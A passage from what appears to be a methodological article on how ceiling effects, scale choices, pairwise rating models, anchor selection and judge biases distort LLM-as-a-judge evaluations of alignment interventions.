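Human ratings of the same kind of output can settle that question, and in ConVAWG they point to leniency on at least one criterion. All four judges gave the conversations that GPT-5.2 wrote from one prompt an average of 5.00, the maximum, for how faithfully they reflected patterns of abuse. Human annotators gave those conversations 3.80 and ConVAWG's 4.75, whereas the judges put the two systems within 0.01 points of each other. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the judges were lenient towards short conversations that closely restate the scenario. The annotators rated only ten scenarios, but the difference is large. Self-preference can't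 fully explain it, because three of the judges were not GPT models.

The study validated its judges only on ConVAWG's own conversations, which people and judges both rated highly, so the validation would not have revealed this problem. On those conversations, each judge's agreement with the human raters on this criterion was between 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Validating a judge on one system's good answers shows little about how it scores worse answers from another system.

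### How a cap can create a difference between two effects

To test whether an intervention helps a weak model more than a strong one, researchers usually use a difference-in-differences, which subtracts one model's score change from the other's. Suppose the intervention adds exactly one point of latent quality to each model, taking the weak model from 8 to 9 and the strong one from 10 to 11. The weak model's average score rises by 0.84 and the strong model's by 0.37. The intervention seems to help the weak model 0.47 points more, although the true difference is zero.

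Collecting more answers makes this error look more convincing. With 100 independent answers from each model before the intervention and 100 after, the false difference would be about 2.2 standard errors from zero on average, enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard. With 400 answers in each group, it would be about 4.4 standard errors from zero.

A cap can also hide or reverse a real difference. The strong model starts with an average score of 9.40, so even if the intervention made all its answers perfect, it would gain only 0.60 points, less than the weak model's gain of 0.84.

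One way to detect the problem is to describe the same scores in several ways and check whether the conclusion holds, which it doesn't in this example.

| Summary of the same scores | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in average score | 0.84 points | 0.37 points |
| Share of the remaining distance to 10 that the intervention removed | 41% | 62% |
| Rise in the share of answers scoring 10 | 16 percentage points | 25 percentage points |

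The intervention helps the weak model more under the first summary but the strong model more under the other two. Because the summaries disagree and none of them is the correct one, the data do not support a claim about which model benefited more.

*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) applies this check to accuracy figures. It compares a gain on the easy part of a benchmark, from 17% to 62%, with a gain on real data, from 57% to 66%. In all eight training runs, the benchmark gain was larger in percentage points, in log-odds and as a share of the remaining errors, so the difference is unlikely to come from the scale. The size of the difference is less certain, because 60% of the benchmark gain failed to carry over to real data by one measure and about 80% by the other two.

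The table of grades used to check for dominance can also help here. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020), a study of how mass shootings affect attitudes to gun control, estimates a separate effect at each cut-off and points out that analysing a single cut-off recovers only one of these effects. A ten-point scale has nine cut-offs, so a paper that reports only the share of 10s leaves out eight. If two models differ in the share of their answers that reach 7 or 8, where both shares could still rise or fall, the difference is harder to attribute to the cap.

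There is some evidence from human ratings that interactions depend more than simple effects on the assumption that grades are equally spaced. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) analysed viewers' ratings of video captions with a model that makes this assumption, then again with an ordinal model. Terms that were statistically significant in one analysis, including the main effects of the captions' source and delay, were generally significant in the other. The exception was a three-way interaction. One term in one study is weak evidence, but one would expect such a term to depend most on the scale, since it compares differences between differences.

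### A drop that a ceiling did not explain

Odd results near the top of a scale can have causes other than a ceiling. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that an earlier evaluation had given the text some score below 4. The note lowered the average scores of seven judges by more than chance would explain. The average drop across all eight was about 0.25 points.

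A ceiling could in principle produce such a drop. If the note only made the scores more erratic, scores near 5 could move down but not up, and the average would fall. The capped model shows how large this can be. With a latent mean of 10, doubling the standard deviation from 1.5 to 3 lowers the average score from 9.40 to 8.80, although average quality hasn't changed. (An intervention that makes a strong model's answers less consistent, but no worse on average, would look harmful for the same reason.)

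Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this explanation by excluding the scores closest to the top, leaving 60 combinations of judge and text whose average score without the note was at least 3.0 but below 4.5. The note lowered the score in 50 of these, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23 points, almost as much as in the full data. The ceiling therefore can't be the main cause, though it may have affected the size of the drop. Scores closer to the top fell further in a simple regression, but the estimate became too imprecise to interpret once the researchers accounted for differences between judges and kinds of task.

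Other researchers can run the same check if they average many calls for each baseline score. Kapetanovic and colleagues used as many as 400 calls per baseline average, so these averages contained little noise. With a single score per answer, some of the answers selected for a low first score would have scored low by chance and would tend to score higher the second time.

### Which remedies work?

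The most direct remedy is to use harder prompts. In the capped model, prompts that lower the quality of every answer by two points change the three visible gaps from 0.84, 0.63 and 0.37 to 0.99, 0.95 and 0.84, so the improvements look nearly equal, as they should. But the effect on hard prompts may differ from the effect on the prompts users send, so a developer may need to report both.

Judges may also fail to recognise a good answer when the prompt is very hard. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on model-written solutions to research-level mathematics problems. The judges ranked a correct solution above a wrong one only 66–71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Measuring how much each solution helped a model solve related problems with known answers raised the figures to 71–80%. That method needs suitable related problems, which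 would be hard to write for qualities such as tact or honesty.

A stricter rubric works like harder prompts if it raises the standard for full marks. Asking the judge for lower numbers would only shift the scores, without separating the answers at the top. Low scores also don't prove that a judge has become more discerning. With a plain prompt, Gemma 3 27B, one of the judges that Mehrabi and colleagues tested, gave the reference answers for question answering an average of only 2.29 out of 5. Its scores weren't crowded near the maximum, but it was marking down answers that served as the standard. Other prompts brought its scores into line with the other judges'. A developer who tightens a rubric should therefore check that reference answers still score well and flawed ones score badly.

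A judge can grade more strictly when it has the solution to a question. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had judges rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, answers known to be right or wrong. Without the solution, correct answers averaged 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32. With the solution in the prompt, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap more than doubled, from 1.59 to 3.30 points. The judges had both overrated incorrect answers and underrated correct ones when they lacked the solution. Most of the qualities that alignment researchers ask judges to grade have no such solution, although a reference answer written by an expert may serve a similar purpose.

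Wider scales help less than one might hope. A 10 on a scale from 1 to 10 and a 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 both mean "best", so adding grades doesn't raise the standard for full marks. It only lets the judge distinguish between answers that used to share a grade. Girrbach and colleagues ran their 12 judges on both scales, with these average results:

| Scale | Chosen answer scored higher | Tie | Rejected answer scored higher |
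|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 34% | 53% | 13% |
| 1 to 10 | 43% | 36% | 21% |

The wider scale reduced ties by about 18 percentage points. About 9 of those points became agreements with the preference data and 8 became disagreements, which is barely better than chance. Llama3 70B did better, adding 11 points of agreement and 4 of disagreement, so it is worth testing a wider scale with the intended judge. Weighting scores by the judge's probabilities raised average accuracy by up to 5 percentage points over the ten-point scale. But a weighted average can't exceed the top grade either, so two answers that the judge is almost certain to give a 10 will remain almost tied. Win rates have the same problem, since a model that already wins nearly every comparison can raise its win rate only slightly.

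Finally, a researcher can leave the scores as they are and account for the cap with a Tobit model, which treats a top score as "10 or more" instead of exactly 10. The Tobit model assumes that latent quality follows a normal distribution, and it finds the mean μ and standard deviation σ that make the observed scores most probable. For each score below the cap, it uses the height of the normal curve at that score. For each 10, it uses the probability that latent quality exceeds the cap, 1 − Φ((10 − μ) / σ). If the assumptions of the capped model hold, this method recovers the one-point improvement whatever the evaluated model's starting quality, though with more uncertainty when most scores are at the top.

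*The As-If Machine* (2026) used a Tobit model in two experiments on whether personalised scenarios written by AI change people's attitudes to policy risks. In the second experiment, the scenarios raised the share of people at the top of the scale by 7 to 11 percentage points on all seven questions, and the Tobit estimates of the effects were larger than those from ordinary regression. The Tobit model doesn't enlarge every estimate, though, and in the first experiment it gave no sign that a ceiling had hidden an effect.

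Observed scores cannot confirm a Tobit model's estimates above the cap. These estimates depend on the assumption that the normal curve has the same shape above the highest grade as below it. That assumption is reasonable if a lenient judge has given a 10 to both good and excellent answers, but if the answers are perfect, there is no further quality to estimate. Researchers therefore need to find out why the scores are high before using the model.

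A Tobit model also takes the steps below the cap to be equal. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining several judges on small test sets, avoids that assumption by estimating separate thresholds for each judge:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αθ − βₖ))

Here θ is the latent quality of the answer, α describes how sharply the judge responds to quality, and βₖ sets the quality required for grade k. A lenient judge has a low threshold for the top grade. Suppose two answers have latent quality 0.5 and 1.5, and two judges both have α equal to 2. If the lenient judge's top threshold is at a quality of −0.5, it gives the answers the top grade with probabilities of 88% and 98%. If the strict judge's is at 1, the probabilities are 27% and 73%. The strict judge's grades provide most of the information about which answer is better, and the method can use them without discarding what the lenient judge's grades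 show about weaker answers.

*AGORA* derives its unit by assuming that latent quality follows a normal distribution. Models of this kind cannot estimate thresholds for grades that a judge never uses, so if every judge gives every answer a 5, they have no thresholds to estimate. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the less extreme example of a judge that answers only 3, 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which leaves two thresholds to estimate instead of four.

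## Do pairwise comparisons give a cardinal scale?

Pairwise verdicts avoid several problems with pointwise scores. A judge that reads two answers side by side can pick the better one even if both would score 10. It never chooses a number, so it can't overuse an 8 or space its grades unevenly. If it is equally severe with both answers, its severity doesn't affect the verdict.

A single verdict ranks two answers but doesn't measure the distance between them. From many verdicts, researchers can estimate how often one answer or model beats another, and two statistical models that long predate LLMs convert these win rates into distances. If either statistical model correctly describes a judge, the judge's verdicts give an interval scale.

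### From win rates to differences in quality

Suppose each answer has a latent quality θ, which the judge perceives with some random error. The judge picks whichever answer seems better at the time, so A beats B unless the errors overturn A's lead:

P(A beats B) = P(error on B − error on A < θ_A − θ_B)

Errors often overturn a small lead and rarely overturn a large one, which is why the win rate carries information about the size of the lead. To calculate that size, we need to know how the errors are distributed. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the most popular choice in 1952. In their model, the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one:

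P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Dividing this by the probability that B wins gives the odds, which are e^(θ_A − θ_B). Taking the logarithm gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ_A − θ_B

The log-odds of winning therefore equal the difference in latent quality. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, and a 90% win rate to a gap of 2.20, which is 5.4 times as large.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927, with normally distributed errors:

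P(A beats B) = Φ((θ_A − θ_B) / s)

Here s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors, and Φ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The gap is 0.25s for a win rate of 60% and 1.28s for a win rate of 90%, so the second gap is 5.1 times the first.

Under both models, adding a constant to every θ leaves all the win rates unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary too. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, write the rule with a scaling factor chosen to make the numbers readable. Chess federations and many LLM leaderboards use Elo points, where the difference between two ratings is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds that the higher-rated side wins. In an example from *GenAI Arena* (2024), a model rated 1,200 should beat one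 rated 1,100 about 64% of the time. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because any other relabelling would change the differences and therefore the predicted win rates. So if the model is true, it is meaningful to say that one gap is twice another.

### Testing whether the gaps add up

On any interval scale, the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Under Bradley-Terry, these gaps are log-odds, so the odds multiply. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, both odds are 1.5, so A's odds against C should be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a win rate of 2.25 / 3.25, or 69%. A researcher can test this prediction by comparing A and C directly.

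| A beats B, and B beats C | Bradley-Terry's prediction for A against C | Thurstone's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% |
| 75% | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% |

The two models nearly agree on moderate win rates but disagree at the extremes, where it is also hard to tell which is right. On a benchmark with 805 prompts, the predictions in the last row amount to about ten losses and four losses. The choice of model still affects the relative size of large gaps. A 99% win rate represents a gap 11.3 times as large as a 60% win rate does under Bradley-Terry, but 9.2 times as large under Thurstone.

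Researchers can also test for an interval scale without choosing either curve. They can apply the adding-up condition from *Foundations of Measurement* to win rates, treating a more lopsided pair as having a larger difference. The condition requires that if A beats B at least as often as P beats Q, and B beats C at least as often as Q beats R, then A beats C at least as often as P beats R.

### What the unit measures

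Both models measure quality in units of the judge's error. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 1 means the judge picks the better answer 73% of the time. The unit therefore describes how reliably the judge tells two answers apart, which may differ from how much better one of them is.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate the problem with two improvements. One corrects an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. In both cases, evaluators would choose the improved answer nearly every time, so Bradley-Terry would assign the two improvements the same size.

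The trivial improvement can appear larger when researchers compare whole models, because the win rate then depends on how many answers improve. Suppose one change removes a spelling mistake from every answer and wins 99% of comparisons with the original model. Another removes dangerous advice from one answer in ten and leaves the rest unchanged. If the judge always prefers the corrected answer and splits identical pairs evenly, the safer model wins 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. The Bradley-Terry gap is 4.60 for the spelling fix and 0.20 for the safety fix, a ratio of about 23 to 1.

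A less random judge also stretches the scale. If the judge's errors shrink by half, every gap doubles even though the answers are the same, so a 60% win rate becomes 69% and a 90% win rate becomes 98.8%. The ratios between gaps don't change if the errors shrink equally everywhere. But if a new judge is more reliable on code and no more reliable on personal advice, improvements in code count for more than before.

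In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two judges compare the same answers in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, largely chose answers by position, so its average preferences clustered around 50%. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences clustered near 100% when one model was much better. The measured gap between the same two models can therefore differ widely from one judge to another.

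A perfectly consistent judge always returns the same verdict on a pair of answers, so the win rate for that pair is 0% or 100% and the gap between the answers is infinite. The win rate between two models can still be moderate, but then all the variation comes from differences between prompts. The unit of the scale therefore reflects how consistently one model beats the other from prompt to prompt.

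How reliably evaluators notice a difference can still be a useful unit. A developer who wants to know whether users will notice an improvement might reasonably count it as small if evaluators often miss it. This only works if the judge misses the same things users do. When the advice is dangerous, the developer probably cares about more than what users notice.

### Do judges' verdicts fit the models?

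Neither model can represent a cycle, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu and colleagues looked for cycles in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge normally compares each model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. They took each judge's preference from its token probabilities, calling it twice for each order of the answers. They counted a preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, then repeated the analysis without ties. The table shows the share of instructions on which preferences among three models were non-transitive.

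| Judge and models compared | Ties counted | No ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, models far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, models close together | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, models far apart | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, models close together | 20.9% | 2.0% |

The figures with ties overstate the inconsistency. Suppose a judge follows Bradley-Terry perfectly and prefers A to B and B to C, each with probability 52%. It will then prefer A to C with probability 54%. Under Xu and colleagues' rule, these preferences are two ties and a win, which counts as non-transitive. Without ties, non-transitive preferences are rare for both judges.

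A lack of cycles doesn't show that the judge is good. A judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle, and Xu and colleagues suspect that such fixed biases explain GPT-3.5-Turbo's low figures. When GPT-4-Turbo explained its reasoning before choosing among three closely matched models, its verdicts depended less on the order of the answers, but the non-transitive cases rose from 68 to 153 with ties and from 23 to 47 without them.

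At the level of whole models, Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair in both orders, but the gaps between models didn't always add up. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o (50%), which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. It won 72%, so the gap was about a quarter larger than predicted. Chance could explain one discrepancy of this size, since each win rate from 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points.

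In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) ran a larger test on 1.49 million human votes on 129 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They also used seven datasets from games such as chess. They estimated ratings from half of each dataset and tested whether extra information from that half improved Bradley-Terry's fit to the other half. The extra information would not help if Bradley-Terry were true, but it improved the fit on all eight datasets, with p = 0.001 for Chatbot Arena.

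That result is less damaging than it sounds. The standard version of the test detected no violation in Chatbot Arena, and Tang and colleagues obtained the significant result with another version, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence. With over a million votes, a test can also detect departures that are too small to matter. Tang and colleagues also compared several rating systems by their average prediction error, which would be 0.693 for guessing 50% every time. On Chatbot Arena, Elo's error was 0.6607, and two systems flexible enough to represent cycles did no better, at 0.6611 and 0.6619.

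TrueSkill, a rating system that uses Thurstone's normal curve, scored 0.6611. The votes therefore give little reason to prefer either curve, even though the two curves produce different sizes for large gaps. Good predictions support using a rating to forecast who will win, but the claim that one very large gap is 11 times a small one depends on the choice of curve.

### Gaps can fail to add up without any cycles

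Bertrand and colleagues show that Elo can misrank three players even when there is no cycle. Suppose model 1 beats models 2 and 3 with probability 55% each, and model 2 beats model 3 with probability 95%. Model 1 might be erratic, giving excellent answers to 55% of the prompts and useless answers to the rest. Tang and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry ranks players by their average win rates when all pairs meet equally often. These averages are 55% for model 1, 70% for model 2 and 25% for model 3, so Bradley-Terry ranks model 2 first even though model 1 beats it 55% of the time.

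Without model 3 in the comparison, model 1 would come first. The gap between two models can therefore depend on which other models the researcher included. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that adding near-copies to the pool can also distort Elo ratings. A developer who enters ten variants of one model in a tournament may change the apparent distance between two other models.

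Gaps can also fail to add up when the judge is perfectly consistent on every prompt. Suppose models A, B and C are equally good on half the prompts. On the other half, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 98.8% of the time, as Bradley-Terry predicts from the first two rates.

| Comparison | Easy half | Hard half | All prompts | Bradley-Terry's prediction from the other two rows |
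|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50% | 90% | 70% | |
| B against C | 50% | 90% | 70% | |
| A against C | 50% | 98.8% | 74.4% | 84.5% |

The prediction in the last column is ten points too high because averaging win rates and then taking log-odds gives a different result from taking log-odds on each prompt and then averaging. A researcher who finds an error like this should separate the prompts by type before attributing the error to the judge.

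### How the choice of anchor changes the results

Comparing every pair of models is expensive, so benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare each model only with a fixed opponent, or anchor. Additivity can't be tested with this design. A full tournament of 20 models yields 190 win rates from which to estimate 19 gaps, and the surplus makes it possible to check the fit. With one of the 20 as the anchor, there are only 19 win rates, and Bradley-Terry fits them perfectly whether or not additivity holds.

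The size of a gap can depend heavily on the anchor. In the table above, A beats B directly 70% of the time, a gap of 0.85. With C as the anchor, A wins 74.4% of the time and B wins 70%, which implies a gap between A and B of only 0.22, or a win rate for A over B of about 55%.

Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn. 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline, and any two baselines gave a model the same rank 61% of the time on average. Many of the rank changes may be swaps between models of nearly equal quality. Replacing the single baseline with a full tournament and Bradley-Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, after an adjustment for answer length.

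*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study. Five judges compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, making over 850,000 comparisons. The study then ranked the models by comparing them with one anchor model at a time, and checked each ranking against the one from all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was the mid-ranking Gemma 3 27B, which gave a Kendall correlation of 0.957. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the study, at 0.818. These correlations correspond to about 5 and 21 of the 231 model pairs being ordered differently from the all-pairs ranking.

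A strong anchor works badly because win rates saturate. o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts can't be used to rank the other models. A very weak anchor causes the same problem by losing to nearly every model. A developer can often remove this ceiling effect by choosing a different anchor.

Saturation also wastes data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if the models get different verdicts against the anchor. A researcher needs 617 informative prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model is ahead on 55% of them. With o3 as the anchor, only 45% of prompts are informative on average, so the benchmark would need 1,372 prompts instead of 750.

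Log-odds correct for saturation in principle, because the same change in win rate produces a larger change in log-odds near 0% and 100%. In practice, this also magnifies noise near those extremes. On 750 prompts, turning seven losses into wins raises a model's Elo rating by about 6 points if it started with 375 wins, but by about 111 points if it started with 735.

This stretching can change which of two effects looks larger. In Wu and colleagues' experiment on UltraFeedback, the penalty added more percentage points to LLaMA-3's win rate (23% to 34%) than to Qwen's (1% to 3%). But if we count ties as losses, Qwen's log-odds of winning rose by 1.12 and LLaMA-3's by 0.55. Qwen's increase depends on a few wins, so it is weak evidence that the penalty helped Qwen twice as much.

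The choice of anchor can matter as much as the choice of judge. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared rankings with Chatbot Arena's, changing the judge moved the Kendall correlation by up to 0.18, and changing the anchor moved it by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. Pairwise verdicts also depend on the judge. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges compared nine systems, and their Kendall correlations with human votes ranged from 0.167 to 0.889.

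Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured only rankings, so their results don't show how much the gaps changed. They advise testing a new method against the one it is meant to improve on. For an intervention, that means comparing the treated model directly with the untreated one. Interpreting the win rate then requires no assumption about additivity, as long as the researcher draws no conclusions about other pairs. Comparing the effects of two interventions on different models would require that assumption again.

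### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum argue that alignment researchers should collect a different kind of data from pairwise comparisons. Suppose model A fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B improves the style on two others, each improvement worth 0.2. B wins on two of the three prompts, but A is far better overall. The verdicts don't show this because they record only which model won each prompt, not by how much.

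Two developers can agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. One may then prefer model A overall while the other prefers model B. Their preference datasets are identical, so any algorithm that uses only those datasets must choose the same model for both developers, and that choice will be wrong for one of them. This is true however many comparisons they supply.

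The Bradley-Terry model is meant to solve this problem by inferring the strength of a preference from its frequency. Whitfill and Slocum object that how often people prefer an answer doesn't show how much the difference matters to them, as in the spelling example, and that most preference datasets contain only one comparison of each pair. They propose asking people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Payments for different prompts share a unit, so one can add them up.

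Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 such judgments from five labelers, on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and from a dataset that Anthropic released. The judgments took roughly 6–10% longer to make than ordinary preferences. One of the higher values, 6.34 after rescaling, was for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures. One of the lower values, 0.13, was for a more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family".

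To test whether the payments help, Whitfill and Slocum modified DPO so that it trains the model to favour the chosen answer by a margin that matches the payment.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with pairs of models that differed on three prompts, few enough for labelers to say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on payments favoured the preferred model 91.7% of the time. This supports the claim that payments add up across prompts better than wins do, at least over three prompts.

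Whitfill and Slocum then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the full dataset.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

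The payments hardly changed how often the model favoured the preferred answer, but they shifted its successes towards the pairs that labelers considered important. Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified which differences were substantive, so those two rows depend on an LLM judge. The Arena-Hard result is weaker support than it looks, because a win rate counts every prompt equally and both models lost over 90% of their comparisons.

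In another experiment, a reward model (a model that scores answers for use in training) supplied the strength of each preference, and the modified method achieved a 50% higher average reward. The experiment measured success on the reward model's own scale, so it shows that training can use cardinal information when it is available, but not that people can provide it.

Whitfill and Slocum also claim that their data contradict Bradley-Terry, because the payments follow a more peaked distribution than the logistic. But Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic distribution only for the errors in comparing one pair, not for how the gaps vary from pair to pair. A dataset full of nearly identical answers would have a peaked distribution of gaps under any model.

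### Is money a better unit?

Unlike grades or win rates, money gives researchers the common unit they need to average across prompts. Labelers can value an improvement in code and an improvement in medical advice in the same currency, and a payment of $5 is worth five payments of $1.

That equivalence assumes that each extra dollar matters equally to the person paying, an assumption economists call quasi-linear utility. This is reasonable for small sums but less plausible when an answer could cause a serious injury, because the payment may then depend more on what the person can afford than on how bad the injury would be.

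The payments in CardinalPrefs were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found no major difference between stated and real payments, but that research concerned other goods, and few people have ever paid to improve one chatbot answer. For some judgments, labelers valued an improvement relative to a reference improvement that counted as 1, rather than in money.

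To combine data from different labelers, Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's payments by the standard deviation of that labeler's payments. This stops a labeler who names large sums from dominating the data and preserves the ratios between each labeler's own payments, but the results are no longer in dollars. If one labeler thinks most of these improvements are trivial and another thinks they matter a great deal, the rescaling removes that disagreement. When labelers judged the same examples in a small separate test, they agreed only about 67% of the time, so the values may depend considerably on who supplies them.

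A more basic objection is that willingness to pay measures value to the payer. A burglar might pay well for clear instructions on picking a lock, and a labeler who doesn't recognise a medical error will pay nothing to correct it. Developers could ask experts instead, or ask what an improvement is worth to everyone it affects, but the answers would depend on the experts' knowledge and moral views as well as the text's quality.

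Asking an LLM judge for the payments would be cheaper, but the judge would again be choosing numbers, and it might choose $5 and $10 too often, just as it does certain grades. Before treating a $10 improvement as twice a $5 one, researchers would need to test whether the judge's payments are additive, for example by asking it to value two corrections separately and then together.

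## When does judge bias create or hide an effect?

Judge bias is a systematic response by the judge to something other than the quality it is asked to rate. Using win rates or payments instead of scores does not remove it. A judge that favours long answers will score them higher, pick them more often and perhaps offer more money for them. This bias cancels out of the score gap between treated and untreated models if their answers are equally long, but not if the intervention makes answers longer.

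### What cancels and what remains

Suppose that a judge's score rises in proportion to quality and also to one irrelevant feature, such as length:

score = constant + (sensitivity × quality) + (bias strength × feature)

Sensitivity is the number of points the judge gives for one unit of quality, and bias strength is the number it gives for one unit of the feature. Subtracting the untreated model's average from the treated model's gives

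observed gap = (sensitivity × true change) + (bias strength × change in the feature)

The constant, which includes the judge's severity, cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's, but a bias toward longer answers can remain in the gap. For example, a judge might add 0.3 points each time an answer of the same quality doubles in length. If the treated model writes twice as much and the observed gap is 0.5 points, length accounts for 0.3 points. The remaining 0.2 are still the true change multiplied by the judge's sensitivity, so removing a bias doesn't give the scores a meaningful unit.

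| Gap due to quality | Change in length | Gap due to length | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | none | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | doubled | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | halved | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 | halved | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | doubled | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The same bias exaggerates the effect in the second row, reverses it in the third, hides it in the fourth and creates one where none exists in the fifth. Collecting more answers doesn't remove the bias. As *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* points out, it only narrows the confidence interval around a biased estimate.

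To correct a gap in this way, a researcher needs to know how much the feature changed and how strongly the judge responds to it. A change in length can be measured by counting words, but the strength of the judge's response is much harder to estimate. The calculation also assumes that the bias is equally strong for both models.

### Position

Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, arises only when the judge sees two answers together. An alignment intervention does not affect it, because the researcher decides which answer comes first. If each model's answers come first equally often, two equally good models each win half the comparisons, however strong the bias is.

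Position bias can hide part of a real difference even when results are averaged over both answer orders. Suppose an unbiased judge would prefer the treated model 70% of the time, a gap of 0.85 in log-odds. A biased judge adds 2 to the log-odds when the treated answer comes first and subtracts 2 when it comes second. The treated model then wins 95% of comparisons in the first order and 24% in the second, for an average of 59%.

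*Accounting for Bias* estimates several biases together on MT-Bench. It adds a term for each bias to a Bradley-Terry model and fits the model jointly to pairwise verdicts and pointwise scores. The last column converts each estimate into a win rate between two otherwise equal answers.

| Bias | Estimate in log-odds | Printed 95% interval | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer comes first | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 | 46% |
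| Answer is longer by one standard deviation | +0.163 | +0.058 to +0.268 | 54% |
| Answer comes from the judge's model family | +0.411 | none | 60% |

The paper calls the position effect significant, but the printed interval includes zero. The upper limit of +0.076 may be a misprint for −0.076, which would centre the interval on the estimate. A bias of this size would matter little in a balanced design, where it would lower a 70% win rate by about a tenth of a percentage point. But the MT-Bench data were not balanced. Claude-v1's answers came second far more often than first, while LLaMA-13B's mostly came first, so a bias towards the second answer would have helped Claude-v1 and hurt LLaMA-13B.

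### Length

Alignment interventions often change the length of answers. Training a model to add warnings or explain its refusals lengthens its answers, while a system prompt that asks for directness shortens them. The length effect in the joint model is modest, but a bias that gives the longer of two equally good answers 54% of wins could account for most of the amount by which an intervention's 55% win rate exceeds 50%.

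Length control was an early remedy. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) uses a regression to estimate how the judge's preferences depend on the difference in length, then predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. For example, if a treated model's answers are one standard deviation longer and win 60% of comparisons, the log-odds of winning are 0.405. Subtracting the MT-Bench estimate of 0.163 leaves 0.242, a win rate of 56%.

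This adjustment removes only the part of the gap that correlates with length, so a judge's preference for its own model family would remain. It also assumes that the length effect estimated by the regression is a bias. If longer answers win because they contain more of what the user needs, length control removes a real improvement.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) shows how easily one could mistake the effect of completeness for length bias in a regression. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded all the answers, using published marking criteria for most questions. On a typical question, longer answers tended to score higher, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74 depending on the judge. Yet although Sonnet's answers were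 2.3 times as long as Luna's, the two models' average scores differed by less than 1% of full marks. Lin argues that within a question, the more complete answer tends to be both longer and better.

Lin concludes that there is no evidence of length bias when judges grade against a rubric. This is encouraging, but the conclusion depends on how good the answers were. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse than Luna's, a reward for length could have offset the difference in quality, and no humans graded the answers. Most alignment evaluations also lack the official answers that these judges relied on. When Lin removed both the criteria and the official answers from twelve questions, scores rose by 7% of full marks and the judges' agreement fell from 0.88 to 0.63. The experiment doesn't show whether a length bias also appeared.

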